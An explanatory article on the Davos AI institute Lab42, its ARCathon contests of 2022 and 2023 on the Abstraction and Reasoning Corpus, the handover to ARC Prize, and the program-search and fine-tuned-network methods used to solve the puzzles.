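# Lab42 in Davos and the ARCathon competitions on abstract reasoning

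## Who founded and funded Lab42, and the test it chose

Lab42 is an artificial intelligence research institute in Davos, Switzerland. It opened in July 2022 to build "human-level AI", which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle unfamiliar problems across the range that people can. In 2022 and 2023 Lab42 ran two prize competitions, the ARCathons, in which entrants wrote programs to solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC is a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. For years programs solved few of the puzzles, although people could solve most of them. Programs have since closed that gap, and *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well models infer the rules behind the puzzles, describes ARC as nearly saturated.

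### From Mindfire to Villa Fontana

Lab42 grew out of the Mindfire Foundation, a non-profit that the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann started in 2017. Kaufmann had worked at the University of Zurich's AI laboratory and founded Starmind, a software company, in 2010, according to the World Economic Forum's *Pascal Kaufmann*. Swissinfo's *The human brain in machine form* reported from an event on the fringes of the Forum that he thought researchers could uncover the basic secrets of the human brain within a lifetime, and that humanity would need AI to survive.

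His first plan, as the trade promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise described it, was to bring 100 leading minds to the Swiss mountains for two weeks, and to repeat this with new people until they had worked out how the mind operates. Mindfire held a smaller gathering, "Mission-1", in Davos in May 2018. It invited 50 experts for a week of seminars and discussion and billed the event as the first of ten missions, according to the business promotion agency Greater Zurich Area. Participants could mark their ideas with blockchain-based "mindtokens", which they could trade and which gave them voting rights. The tokens were meant to let people share an idea without losing their claim to it.

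Mindfire's *AI for science* traces Lab42 to the results and feedback of that week. The new institute was to replace occasional meetings with a permanent house and an online community. Lab42 (2022) announced its opening on 25 May 2022, during the World Economic Forum, and invited enthusiasts everywhere to join an "ARC-2 challenge". This was a plan with Chollet to collect new puzzles from the public, and the most successful participants would have their names carved in stone in the Swiss Alps. ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, did not appear until March 2025. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist, praised the institute for setting up an independent advisory board and its own ethics team.

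Lab42 opened on 1 July 2022 at Villa Fontana, a historic house in the centre of Davos. Kaufmann is the founder, and the Mindfire Foundation operates the institute. In the interview *Rolf Pfister*, Berndt (2026) introduces Pfister, whose background is in the philosophy of science, as co-founder and director of research.

Donations fund Lab42's work. In early 2023 the donors included Swiss cantons, the municipality of Davos, the motor manufacturer Maxon Motor, the banks UBS and GKB, and other private backers whom Kaufmann did not name, according to Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*. At the time, Lab42 employed about a dozen researchers, and around 100 scientists and partners had visited since it opened. Swissinfo gave no sums, so it is unclear what share of the money came from public, corporate or anonymous donors.

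Lab42 presented itself as a home for "politically neutral" AI, but outsiders will find it difficult to judge its independence while some of its funders remain anonymous. Philipp Wilhelm, the mayor of Davos, told Swissinfo that the world needed a third centre of AI research besides China and the United States, one that was neither a corporation nor a state enterprise. Kaufmann argued that Europe could catch up with both countries once it knew the principle of intelligence, since in his view they were mostly refining deep learning and brute force. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, who studies AI governance at ETH Zurich, agreed that Switzerland was a credible host for international research, but warned that rivalry between the great powers was making cooperation harder.

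### Why a laboratory would run contests

Lab42 began with a criticism of existing AI. Kaufmann said at the announcement that current systems beat people at chess and any other rule-based task but fail in entirely new, unforeseen situations. Chollet added that models could perform tasks perfectly without showing intelligence, so the field needed new ways to measure it. When ChatGPT arrived that November, Pfister found it impressive but still thought it lacked any understanding of the world and was therefore unreliable. An article from Academia Raetica, the research association of the canton of Graubünden, gave the example of a language model that had been trained on 48 million scientific publications and still cited papers that did not exist.

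Lab42 believed that more data would not fix this, because nobody yet knew the principles of intelligence. Those principles might still be simple. In a call for essays, *3500 USD Essay Challenge*, Schmid (2022) made a comparison with flight. More than 4,000 years passed between the oldest known picture of a flying human and the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, but the aerodynamics now looks almost trivial. The analogy is suggestive. It cannot show that intelligence has a similarly compact explanation, but it does explain why an institute with a dozen researchers thought it had a chance of finding one.

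If the missing idea could come from anyone, an open contest is a cheap way to look for it. Lab42 set puzzles that existing methods could not solve, paid the people whose programs did best and invited them to Davos to join its research. Kaufmann thought that a real breakthrough would take hundreds of thousands of scientists working together. The essay contest, "On the Principles of Intelligence", extended the search to people who do not program. It sought entries from philosophy, biology and the arts, and closed at the end of December 2022. A music student took third place. In May 2023, the Australian National University's *Prize-Winning Essay* (2023) reported that Darryl Mathieson, a philosophy doctoral candidate, had also taken third place in a Lab42 essay competition, with an essay on AI-powered virtual environments. Puzzle entries are easier to judge than essays because an organiser can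 run each program and count the correct answers instead of deciding which ideas sound promising.

Lab42 remains active, though apparently on a smaller scale. Academia Raetica's directory entry *Lab42* gives a staff of seven and describes the goal as an "artificial scientist" that can think creatively and learn from any available information. Researchers held a hackathon at the villa during the World Economic Forum in January 2025. In December 2025, Pfister wrote in the Davoser Zeitung that the institute was developing entirely new approaches to AI, which should make safe and comprehensible decisions and cope with an untidy kitchen or a sudden change of plan. He also mentioned public talks and workshops and invited supporters to get in touch. In 2026 Kaufmann, by then described as founder and chief executive of both Mindfire and Lab42, spoke on a panel about the future of intelligence at AI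 House Davos, according to DIZH's *ZHAW digital in Davos*.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

ARC suited Lab42 because the theory of intelligence behind it matched the institute's complaint. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been wrong to compare programs with people at particular tasks, such as board games, and treat a high level of skill as a sign of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a program can reach almost any level of skill at one task and remain useless at every other.

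Skill does indicate intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could use that ability to learn other things. A chess program may have no such ability, and in Chollet's view its play reflects the intelligence of the people who built it.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition has four ingredients:

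- **Scope** is the range of tasks under consideration.
- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts.
- **Experience** is what it sees while learning a task.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how much the test demands beyond what the training already gave away.

Leaving out the weights, the score for a single task has the form

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over all the tasks in the scope. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and one of them needed half the practice. If they started with the same knowledge, that one is the more intelligent. A system that arrives with the solution built in gets almost no credit, because for that system the task involves hardly any generalization. Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. He wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and Mindfire placed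 it at the core of Lab42's competitions.

### How an ARC task works

ARC is Chollet's attempt to turn the definition into a test. Each task has its own hidden rule for changing one grid into another. The solver sees an average of 3.3 worked examples, each with an input grid and its output. It then receives a new input, occasionally two or three, and must produce the output for each. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

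A very small task, invented here for illustration, could look like this, with B for blue, G for green, R for red and Y for yellow:

```
            Input      Output

Example 1   G G        G G G G
            Y Y        Y Y Y Y

Example 2   B R        B R R B
            G B        G B B G

Test        R Y        ?
            B R
```

In both examples the output has as many rows as the input and twice as many columns, so the answer should be 2 cells high and 4 wide. The left half of each output repeats the input. What fills the right half? Example 1 fits two different rules: attach a second copy of the grid, or attach its mirror image. Example 2 separates them. A plain copy would make the top row blue, red, blue, red, but the row is in fact blue, red, red, blue. The rule is to join the grid to its mirror image, and the answer to the test is:

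```
R Y Y R
B R R B
```

The solver has to build this grid from scratch, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, with no feedback except "correct" or "incorrect". A system's score is the share of tasks it solves completely.

The puzzles avoid words, pictures of real things and anything else a solver would have to learn at school. They rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, basic expectations that humans seem to have from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. This is meant to give people and machines a similar starting point, although Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled what humans know innately.

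He published 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks and kept another 200 hidden. The hidden tasks matter because a programmer who can see a puzzle can solve it personally and write the answer into the program. The competitions of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 all took their final rankings from a private test set of 100 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, so each task was worth one percentage point. (ARC Prize is the competition and foundation that took over from the ARCathons in 2024. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for the original corpus.)

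### How well people do

Published human scores range from 64% to 98%, largely because researchers tested different people on different tasks. The highest scores, 97% and 98%, come from two people who tried the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that between them they solved every task. This shows that people can solve the private tasks, but two people are too few to tell us much about how the average person would score.

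LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave better evidence on that point in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks from the 800 public tasks. Participants had three attempts per task and no time limit, and received $10 plus a possible $1 bonus. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks, or 59.9% and 47.8% when counting only the first attempt.

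About a third of the people who worked on evaluation tasks solved all the ones they tried, and about a sixth solved none. Of the 946 people in this group, 242 dropped out, so LeGris and colleagues calculated what the results would have been if the dropouts had failed every task they skipped, and if they had solved every one. That gave a range of 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, although only about ten or twelve people tried each one.

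Lab42's own figure for human accuracy is 80%. Academia Raetica's *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), a sponsored newspaper article that Pfister co-wrote, gives this figure without a source. It is close to the 83.8% that an earlier study found on just 40 of the training tasks, but it is too high for the harder evaluation tasks if the participants in *H-ARC* are typical. ARC Prize goes further and calls the puzzles "trivial for humans", which is hard to reconcile with online workers failing more than a third of the evaluation set. It is fairer to say that nearly every task can be solved by some ordinary person, though the average person misses quite a few.

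In 2019, Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make real progress on ARC, but he also suspected that the test had weaknesses. It had only 1,000 tasks, some of which probably overlapped in concept, so a program might solve many of them through a shortcut that didn't resemble intelligence. He proposed public competitions partly because people competing for a prize would soon find such a shortcut if it existed.

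The first such contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations by brute force. It solved about 20% of the private test set, which was the score to beat when Lab42 took up the challenge two years later.

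## The ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, and the handover to ARC Prize

When Lab42 opened in July 2022, the record on ARC's private test set was 29%, up from the score of about 20% that had won the Kaggle contest. Programmers had raised it by combining existing Kaggle entries, which often solved different puzzles, rather than by finding a new method. Phil Dhingra, for example, combined the first- and third-placed programs. They solved 21 and 19 of the 100 private tasks on their own and 29 together, according to *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a list of resources for people working on the puzzles. The third-placed program must therefore have solved at least eight tasks that the winner missed.

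Lab42 wanted its first ARCathon to raise the record to at least 42%, about half the human average of 85% that Academia Raetica gave in its article on the contest.

### How the 2022 contest worked

The contest opened on 1 September 2022 and was free to enter. *Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen künstlichen Intelligenz*, an article from Swico, the trade association of the Swiss digital industry, describes it as a national competition between organisations. Teams of two to five people could represent a company, a school or a single class, and Lab42 hoped for hundreds of teams from across the Swiss economy. According to Academia Raetica, only 118 teams registered, but they came from around the world. The Kaggle contest had drawn almost eight times as many teams with a fifth of the prize money, probably because Kaggle already had a large community of programmers looking for competitions.

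Only one member of each team needed to know how to code. Lab42 offered to do the programming for teams with a promising idea but no programmer. Kaufmann said that the usual deep learning and machine learning approaches had demonstrably failed on ARC, and that creative people from different disciplines had the best chance of finding something new.

Teams could send their code to Lab42 at any time. Lab42 tested it on the private tasks and published the best success rates, so teams could compare their progress without seeing the puzzles. But every published score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, and a team that repeatedly changes and resubmits its program can end up with one that suits those 100 tasks better than it suits ARC in general. Swico mentions no limit on submissions, running time or hardware, and it is unclear whether Lab42 set any.

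Promising programs were to become open source, so anyone could read and reuse the code. Lab42 planned to announce the results at the end of the year and then repeat the contest yearly or quarterly, depending on the response.

### What the winners stood to gain

*ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the prizes at $100,000 for each ARCathon. There is no firm evidence of how Lab42 divided this money, whether part of it depended on reaching 42%, or how much was paid out. Nobody came close to 42% in either year, so if Lab42 had reserved most of the money for a team that reached that target, the winners would have received much less than $100,000 between them.

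Some rewards were not financial. Besides the invitation to Davos, the published success rates gave successful entrants some recognition among other ARC researchers. Lab42 had promised participants in the ARC-2 challenge their names carved in stone, but may never have extended that offer to the ARCathons.

### Six tasks were enough to win in 2022

Lab42 chose the winners on 19 January 2023. According to an article from Academia Raetica, first place went to a student at ETH Zurich, second to the Davos company Mirus Software, and third to a Danish developer of iPhone software. Two of the three winners therefore appear to have been individuals, although the original rules required teams of at least two people. Lab42 may have relaxed the rule, or the article may have described each team by its leading member.

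The student was very probably Michael Hodel. The research article *The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)* gives the winning score as 6%, and *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)* credits a program of Hodel's with solving six private tasks. Shortly after the contest, Lab42 and the first-placed entrant raised the record above 30% by combining existing programs. This also fits Hodel, who has a combined program that solves 31 tasks.

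Hodel won the contest with six tasks, although the record was already 29. Lab42 probably ranked new programs separately from combinations of old ones. If combinations had competed on equal terms, anyone could have beaten Hodel easily with the public Kaggle code. However, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists "armo 2022" among the programs that won earlier competitions, and Armo was a team whose combined program solved 29 tasks. ARC Prize may have meant the best-scoring program of that year rather than the official winner, but as written, its list conflicts with Hodel's win.

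A team from Vanderbilt University tied for fourth place. James Ainooson, a doctoral student, had developed the Visual Imagery Reasoning Language, a small programming language for manipulating images, with help from three other students. His program searched through combinations of the language's operations for one that fitted the examples. Ainooson, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) based the approach on human mental imagery, particularly studies of neurodivergent people who reason visually. The university's announcement gave only the team's rank, but the team cannot have solved more than the winner's six tasks.

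The results were weak. The best new program solved fewer than a third as many private tasks as the Kaggle winner had two years earlier, and the new record came from recombining old code. In May 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) still gave the best score as about 31% and attributed it to a combination of the two leading Kaggle programs. Lab42 had hoped that outsiders would bring a new idea, but there was little sign of one in the scores after one contest.

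### The neural network that won in 2023

MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, took first place in the second ARCathon using deep learning, the field that Kaufmann had ruled out. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) identifies the winning entry as an early version of a system that took a language model and trained it on ARC-style puzzles.

This was surprising at the time because ordinary language models did badly on ARC. In *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, Galanti and Baron (2024) gave four open-source models three tries at each of 50 simpler tasks and counted a task as solved if any try succeeded. No model solved more than two tasks with either of the two prompting methods. In an earlier test on the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 had solved nine at best. The MindsAI result therefore suggested that a network could do much better than general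 chatbots if researchers trained it specifically for the puzzles.

The usual figure for the top score in 2023 is 30%, but it is hard to confirm exactly. Galanti and Baron wrote that the ARCathons had not improved significantly on a success rate of about 30%, and that the program that achieved it used no deep learning. This seems to contradict MindsAI's victory. Both could be true if MindsAI shared first place, or at least the top score, with a team that had combined older programs. Mehran Kazeminia would be the obvious candidate, since a combined program of his, with "arc2023" in its name, solves 31 private tasks. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Cole and Osman mention no tie.

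There is no reliable figure for the number of entrants in the 2023 contest, and it is unclear how far Lab42 changed the rules from the year before. Cole and Osman say they later tested their system on the private tasks with two hours on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and two attempts at each answer. They attribute the computing limits to the competition environments they had available, so these may well have been Kaggle's limits rather than Lab42's.

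Simon Strandgaard kept competing without getting near the top. His program solves eight private tasks, which appears to be his 2023 total and is about a quarter of what the leaders solved. He may have solved three in 2022, which would mean he more than doubled his score in a year, but that figure lacks a firm source. He was more influential for the tools he built, which include software for viewing the puzzles and for predicting the size of an answer grid, and a browser game that records each step people take while solving a task. ARC Prize (2024) later thanked him as a "community ambassador" and a prolific contributor of open-source code.

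### The record after the contest

Lab42 kept its leaderboard open after the second ARCathon, and Cole's team continued to improve. By early 2024, Cole held the record with 34 private tasks, according to *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*. *Business Understanding*, a set of notes by an entrant in the next competition, also gives 34%, while ARC Prize gives 33%, one task fewer, as the record from which that competition started. Neither figure is an ARCathon result, though both are easily mistaken for one because Lab42 published the scores in the same place.

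The following scores from the list show the gap between the new programs and the combinations. Most have no date in the list, so they are not a ranking for either year.

| Program | Private tasks solved (of 100) | Type |
|---|---:|---|
| Jack Cole's team, early 2024 | 34 | Trained neural network |
| Michael Hodel, combined program | 31 | Combination |
| Mehran Kazeminia | 31 | Combination |
| Armo | 29 | Combination |
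| Kaggle winner, 2020 | 21 | Single program |
| Simon Strandgaard | 8 | Single program |
| Michael Hodel, own program | 6 | Single program |

Cole led the best combinations by only three tasks, a small margin on a test of this size. But the combinations could not improve much further unless someone wrote better programs to put into them, whereas MindsAI was still improving its own system.

### What became of the ARC-2 challenge

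The ARC-2 challenge was Lab42's attempt to replace the test itself. According to Lab42, registration ran until 1 July 2022. By September, according to Swico, the plan was for the public to create thousands of additional tasks before the end of the year, with prizes for contributors. People could draw and submit tasks using ARCreate, an editor on Lab42's website. Lab42 may also have planned a yearly contest on the new tasks with a goal of 90%, but there is no firm source for this.

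The case for new puzzles was strong. ARC Prize estimated that by the end of 2024 programmers had tested roughly 10,000 submissions on the same 100 private tasks, which increased the risk of programs that suited only those tasks. The public could have supplied new puzzles cheaply, but these would not have been ideal as secret tasks, since whoever draws a puzzle also knows its answer.

The collection was behind schedule by January 2023, when Lab42 was still describing an extension of ARC as its next step. ARC Prize, not Lab42, eventually released the harder test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, thanks members of Ndea, an AI company that Chollet co-founded, for contributing candidate tasks. Most of the sessions in which people tried out the puzzles took place in San Diego. The new test fulfilled the purpose of the ARC-2 challenge, but it is unclear whether it includes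 any of the tasks that the public drew for Lab42.

### ARC Prize takes over

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. They believed progress towards AGI had stalled because nearly everyone was building larger language models, and they wanted to pay people to try other approaches. The competition returned to Kaggle and drew 1,430 teams, about twelve times as many as registered for the first ARCathon. ARC Prize counted 17,789 entries.

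Most of the million dollars depended on a score of 85%, which nobody reached. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced prizes totaling $137,500, with $50,000 for the five best eligible programs and $87,500 for research papers. That is not far above the $100,000 for each ARCathon, if Lab42 paid its prizes in full. The larger fund still attracted attention that Lab42 had not. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles.

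The new organisers also separated the prize competition from tests of commercial AI models. Entries for the prizes had to run on Kaggle without internet access, which kept the private tasks secret but excluded models that run only on their makers' servers. ARC Prize gave those models a public leaderboard with no prize money and much looser limits on computing. It scored them on a semi-private set of 100 further tasks, which the organisers had to send to outside companies and so could not keep completely secret. To check the new tasks, ARC Prize ran older programs on them. The 2020 Kaggle winner solved 17% of the semi-private set and 21% of the private set, which is a reason to be careful when comparing scores on the two sets.

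Open-source code had been part of Lab42's plan from the beginning, but ARC Prize made it a condition of payment. MindsAI, which had won the previous contest, achieved the highest score of 2024 but received no prize because it chose not to publish its code. ARC Prize acknowledged that the condition did not suit well-funded start-ups and planned to redesign its leaderboards for 2025.

Lab42 helped with the change of organiser. ARC Prize thanked Rolf Pfister, Oliver Schmid and Hansueli Jud for their expertise and for a smooth transition, and called their contributions "significant" both to the larger competition and to initiatives such as ARC-AGI-2. It did not say what each of them had done, so the thanks do not show that any of them designed tasks for the new test. Among the entrants, Cole and Osman carried on with MindsAI, and Hodel joined them for the 2024 competition.

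## Two ways to solve ARC: written programs and trained networks

Michael Hodel and MindsAI won the two ARCathons with different methods. Hodel's entry searched for a program that turned every example input into its output, then ran that program on the test input. MindsAI trained a neural network to produce the answer grid directly.

When Lab42 opened, the evidence favoured written programs over trained networks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 Kaggle contest. OpenAI's GPT-3 had solved none of the public evaluation tasks.

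### Hodel's language for grid puzzles

A program search needs a set of operations to combine. Hodel wrote 160 of them by hand over several months, according to Hogan's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, a blog post from the software start-up Agemo. Together they form a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of problem. Some operations rotate, mirror, resize or join grids. Others fill areas with a colour, count colours, or pick out "objects", which are patches of one colour that stand out from the background.

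Hodel looked only at the 400 training tasks while designing the language. Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), who built on the language in *CodeIt*, considered this important because the winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest had also used the evaluation tasks. The drawback is that Hodel's functions may be unable to express solutions to some evaluation tasks.

Hodel also wrote a solution to every training task, the longest of which runs to 58 lines. The mirror-image puzzle described earlier needs only two:

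```
x1 = vmirror(I)
O  = hconcat(I, x1)
```

`I` is the input grid and `O` is the output. The first line swaps left and right, and the second places the original and its mirror image side by side.

Most solutions are less obvious. Andrews (2024) reproduces one in *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge*, for a puzzle that a person might describe as "colour in the holes". Hodel's six-line solution splits the grid into objects, keeps the black ones, uses two lines to build a test for whether an object touches the edge, keeps the objects that don't, and fills them with yellow. Andrews found the code hard for people to read and gave the functions plainer names before showing it to a language model.

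### Why search gets expensive

A computer that does not know the rule has to find such lines by trial and error. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs, not counting the choice of colours or objects for each step. With all 160 of Hodel's functions, there are about 655 million four-step programs. A good search can skip combinations that make no sense, but many puzzles need far more than four steps. When Hodel later wrote more general solutions to the training tasks, the median one used 18 function calls. A hundred operations can form 10<sup>36</sup> chains of that length.

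Even small changes to a correct program can produce a very large number of variants. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the wrong answers that people give to the training tasks. They tried every possible single-line rewrite of Hodel's solutions, which took more than 16 million edits and reproduced only about a quarter of the wrong answers. A language model that could propose changes to several lines at once reproduced about half.

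Brute-force search went further on the original ARC corpus than Hodel's six tasks suggest. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private test set, and a later entrant, Agnis Liukis, reached 40% with a single brute-force program. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on program synthesis for ARC, nevertheless concludes that brute-force search "cannot be a solution to ARC and AGI".

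The main advantage of a program is that the solver can test it on the task's examples before submitting an answer. If the program gets any example wrong, the solver can discard it and keep searching. Anyone can also read the finished program to see what rule it applies, which an answer grid alone doesn't show.

Language models later helped guide the search for programs. In CodeIt, Butt and colleagues trained a small language model on Hodel's solutions and had it write programs for the 400 public evaluation tasks. Most attempts failed, but a program that fails one puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle with the outputs it produced. CodeIt relabelled failed programs in this way and trained the model on them. It solved 59 of the 400 tasks, compared with 42 for random changes to Hodel's solutions and 26 for the brute-force search by Ainooson's team at Vanderbilt. In a separate check,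 it failed on every task whose known solution was longer than 11 lines.

A language model may not need a special language for the puzzles. Hogan reports that a solver based on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 of 100 evaluation tasks with the functions from Hodel's DSL and 18 with ten basic functions and ordinary Python. The difference is small, but it makes sense because models are trained on far more Python than Hodel's DSL.

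### RE-ARC: new examples for old puzzles

Hodel's work also helped people who trained networks. Each task has too few examples to train a network in the usual way, so Hodel published RE-ARC, a collection of programs that make new examples for all 400 training tasks (Hodel, 2024, *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*).

Each task has a generator and a verifier. The generator randomly chooses whatever the task's rule leaves open, such as the grid size or the number, shape and colour of the objects, and produces an input with its output. The verifier is a separate program, written in Hodel's DSL, that computes the output from the input alone. If the two outputs differ, RE-ARC can discard the example. Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, and the median task yields about 1,000 verified examples per second.

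Users control the difficulty by choosing an interval between 0 and 1. The generator draws sizes and quantities from the matching part of each range. If a grid can be 1 to 30 cells high, the interval from 1/3 to 1 gives heights of 10 to 30. If a puzzle can have two to five objects, the interval from 0 to 1/2 gives two or three. A researcher can therefore train a network on small, simple examples and test it on large, crowded ones. The control is imperfect because some quantities depend on each other. For instance, a grid cannot fit the most objects at their largest size.

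For sorting examples after the event, Hodel suggests the score

(P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) ÷ 3

where P is the number of cells, S the number of colours and O the number of objects. Hodel intended it mainly as inspiration for researchers who want to design their own measure.

The verifiers make careless errors less likely, but they cannot show that an example is fair. Hodel wrote both the generator and the verifier for each task, so if he misread the rule, both could be wrong in the same way. For six tasks, the verifier fails on one of Chollet's original examples. Hodel also could not guarantee that people could solve every example the generators produce. More fundamentally, RE-ARC supplies new examples of known puzzles, whereas ARC tests whether a system can solve unknown ones.

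MindsAI added RE-ARC to its training data and reported that this improved performance, but did not say by how much. Chollet and colleagues list RE-ARC among the data sets used for the successful networks of 2024. *ARC-GEN* (2025) introduced another example generator for the same corpus. There is no clear sign that anyone used RE-ARC in 2026, although LeGris and colleagues used Hodel's DSL and solutions that year.

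### How MindsAI trained a network during the test

Cole and Osman thought ARC was closer to perception than to calculation. People can often fill in the right answer more easily than they can write an exact procedure for it, and a program has to handle every detail of every input correctly. The team tried having its network write programs, but in early trials this worked less well than asking it for the answer grid.

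The network is LongT5, a language model built for long texts. It receives the whole task as one piece of text, with a number for each colour and a space between rows. The first input of the mirror-image puzzle becomes "33 44" and its output "3333 4444". LongT5 processes all the examples and the test input together before it starts answering, so it can compare any cell with any other. Before the competition, the team trained it on many artificial puzzles, along with ordinary text and computer code. Code improved its ARC results more than ordinary text did.

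What set MindsAI apart was that the training continued during the test. For each private task, the system follows these steps:

1. Remove one of the example pairs and treat it as a practice question. The system already has the answer.
2. Make many altered copies of this practice task by swapping colours, rotating or reflecting the grids, and reordering the remaining examples.
3. Train the network briefly on the copies, adjusting all of its weights.
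4. Ask the adapted network for the answer to the real test input.

Cole and Osman call this test-time fine-tuning. The alterations do no harm because each one applies to every grid in the task, so the examples still share one rule, even if that rule changes. For example, if we rotate the whole mirror-image puzzle a quarter turn clockwise, the mirror image appears below the original instead of beside it in every example.

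The system can turn a few examples into many versions of a task. With three examples, there are 3 choices of practice question, 2 orders for the remaining pairs and 8 combinations of rotation and reflection, which makes 48 versions. If the task uses four colours, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to recolour it, which brings the total to 241,920. A task that uses all ten colours has about 174 million versions. The system trains on only a small sample of these, and some may be identical if the grids are symmetrical. Because they all come from the same three examples, the versions contain less information than the same number of separate tasks would.

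The mirror-image puzzle shows how the practice can help. Suppose the system removes Example 2. The remaining example fits both a plain copy and a mirror image, so the network may wrongly copy the input. Training on the correct answer to the practice question then pushes the network towards mirroring. Cole and Osman also expected fine-tuning to correct small errors in applying the right rule.

The system then runs the network on several rotated or reflected versions of the real task, turns each prediction back to the original orientation, and chooses the grid that appears most often. Cole and Osman named this procedure AIRV, for "augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote". It works because there are many possible wrong grids and only one right one, so correct predictions are more likely to match. Voting cannot help when the network makes the same mistake in every orientation.

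On the private test set, the fully trained network solved 5 of 100 tasks by itself, 13 with AIRV, and 39 with both fine-tuning and AIRV. In their main text, Cole and Osman describe these improvements as a 2.6-fold gain and a further 3-fold gain. In their abstract, they describe them as boosts of "up to 260%" and "a further 300%", which, taken literally, would bring the score to 72. They give no result for fine-tuning without AIRV, so its effect alone is unclear.

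Earlier training still mattered even with test-time training. A larger version of LongT5 that had seen about a tenth of the training data did better than the main network at first, solving 10 tasks by itself and 18 with AIRV, but it reached only 26 after fine-tuning. The main network seems to have gained more from fine-tuning because it had already trained on more puzzles.

### What the 2024 results showed

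ARC Prize 2024 was the first contest in which strong versions of both methods competed. Prize entries could run for 12 hours on one graphics processor. The public leaderboard, which used the semi-private test set, allowed up to $10,000 of computing per entry, about 1,000 times as much as the prize entries were allowed.

| Entry | Score | Test set | Method |
|---|---:|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Private | Network fine-tuned on each task |
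| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Private | Network fine-tuned on each task |
| Ekin Akyürek and colleagues | 47.5% | Semi-private | Fine-tuned network combined with programs |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | Semi-private | Python programs written by GPT-4o |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Private | Fine-tuned network combined with programs |
| Agnis Liukis ("alijs") | 40% | Private | Brute-force program search |
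| GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private | Direct answer without fine-tuning |

The ARChitects took first prize because MindsAI kept its code private. Cole and Osman give their best 2024 score as 58%, not 55.5%. The higher figure may come from a run outside the contest, but they do not explain the difference.

Fine-tuned networks had the best scores, though written programs had also improved a great deal. GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks when it answered directly. Greenblatt reached 43% by having the same model write thousands of programs for each task and repair the most promising ones. The gain is strong evidence that checking programs against the examples is worthwhile, but the method took a lot of computation. Chollet and colleagues estimated that it would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

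They also reported that the two approaches tended to solve different tasks. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues won the 2024 best paper prize for a study of this pattern. In Cole and Osman's summary, programs did better on tasks that required precise symbolic steps, and direct prediction on more perceptual ones. Akyürek's team came second with a paper on test-time training. Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane came third with a method that searches for a program among a network's internal numerical representations instead of writing it as code.

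Chollet and colleagues concluded that only a combination of the two approaches could compete for the top score, since the best single-approach entries scored around 40%. This is hard to reconcile with MindsAI's result, because Cole and Osman's published method predicts grids without searching for programs, and a version of it had the highest score of the year. The unpublished contest entry may have included more than the published method.

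### A program can fit every example and still be wrong

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches more directly, although on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and without fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 of 120 tasks when it answered directly. When it had to write programs in a DSL of 91 functions, it solved 68 with the best method. Direct answers solved 28 tasks that none of the program methods did, and the program methods together solved 7 that direct answers missed.

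For 27 of those 28 tasks, the researchers had found at least one program that reproduced every example but gave the wrong answer on the test. Checking programs against the examples can therefore eliminate wrong rules, but it often leaves several that fit, and the solver still has to choose the one the puzzle's author intended.

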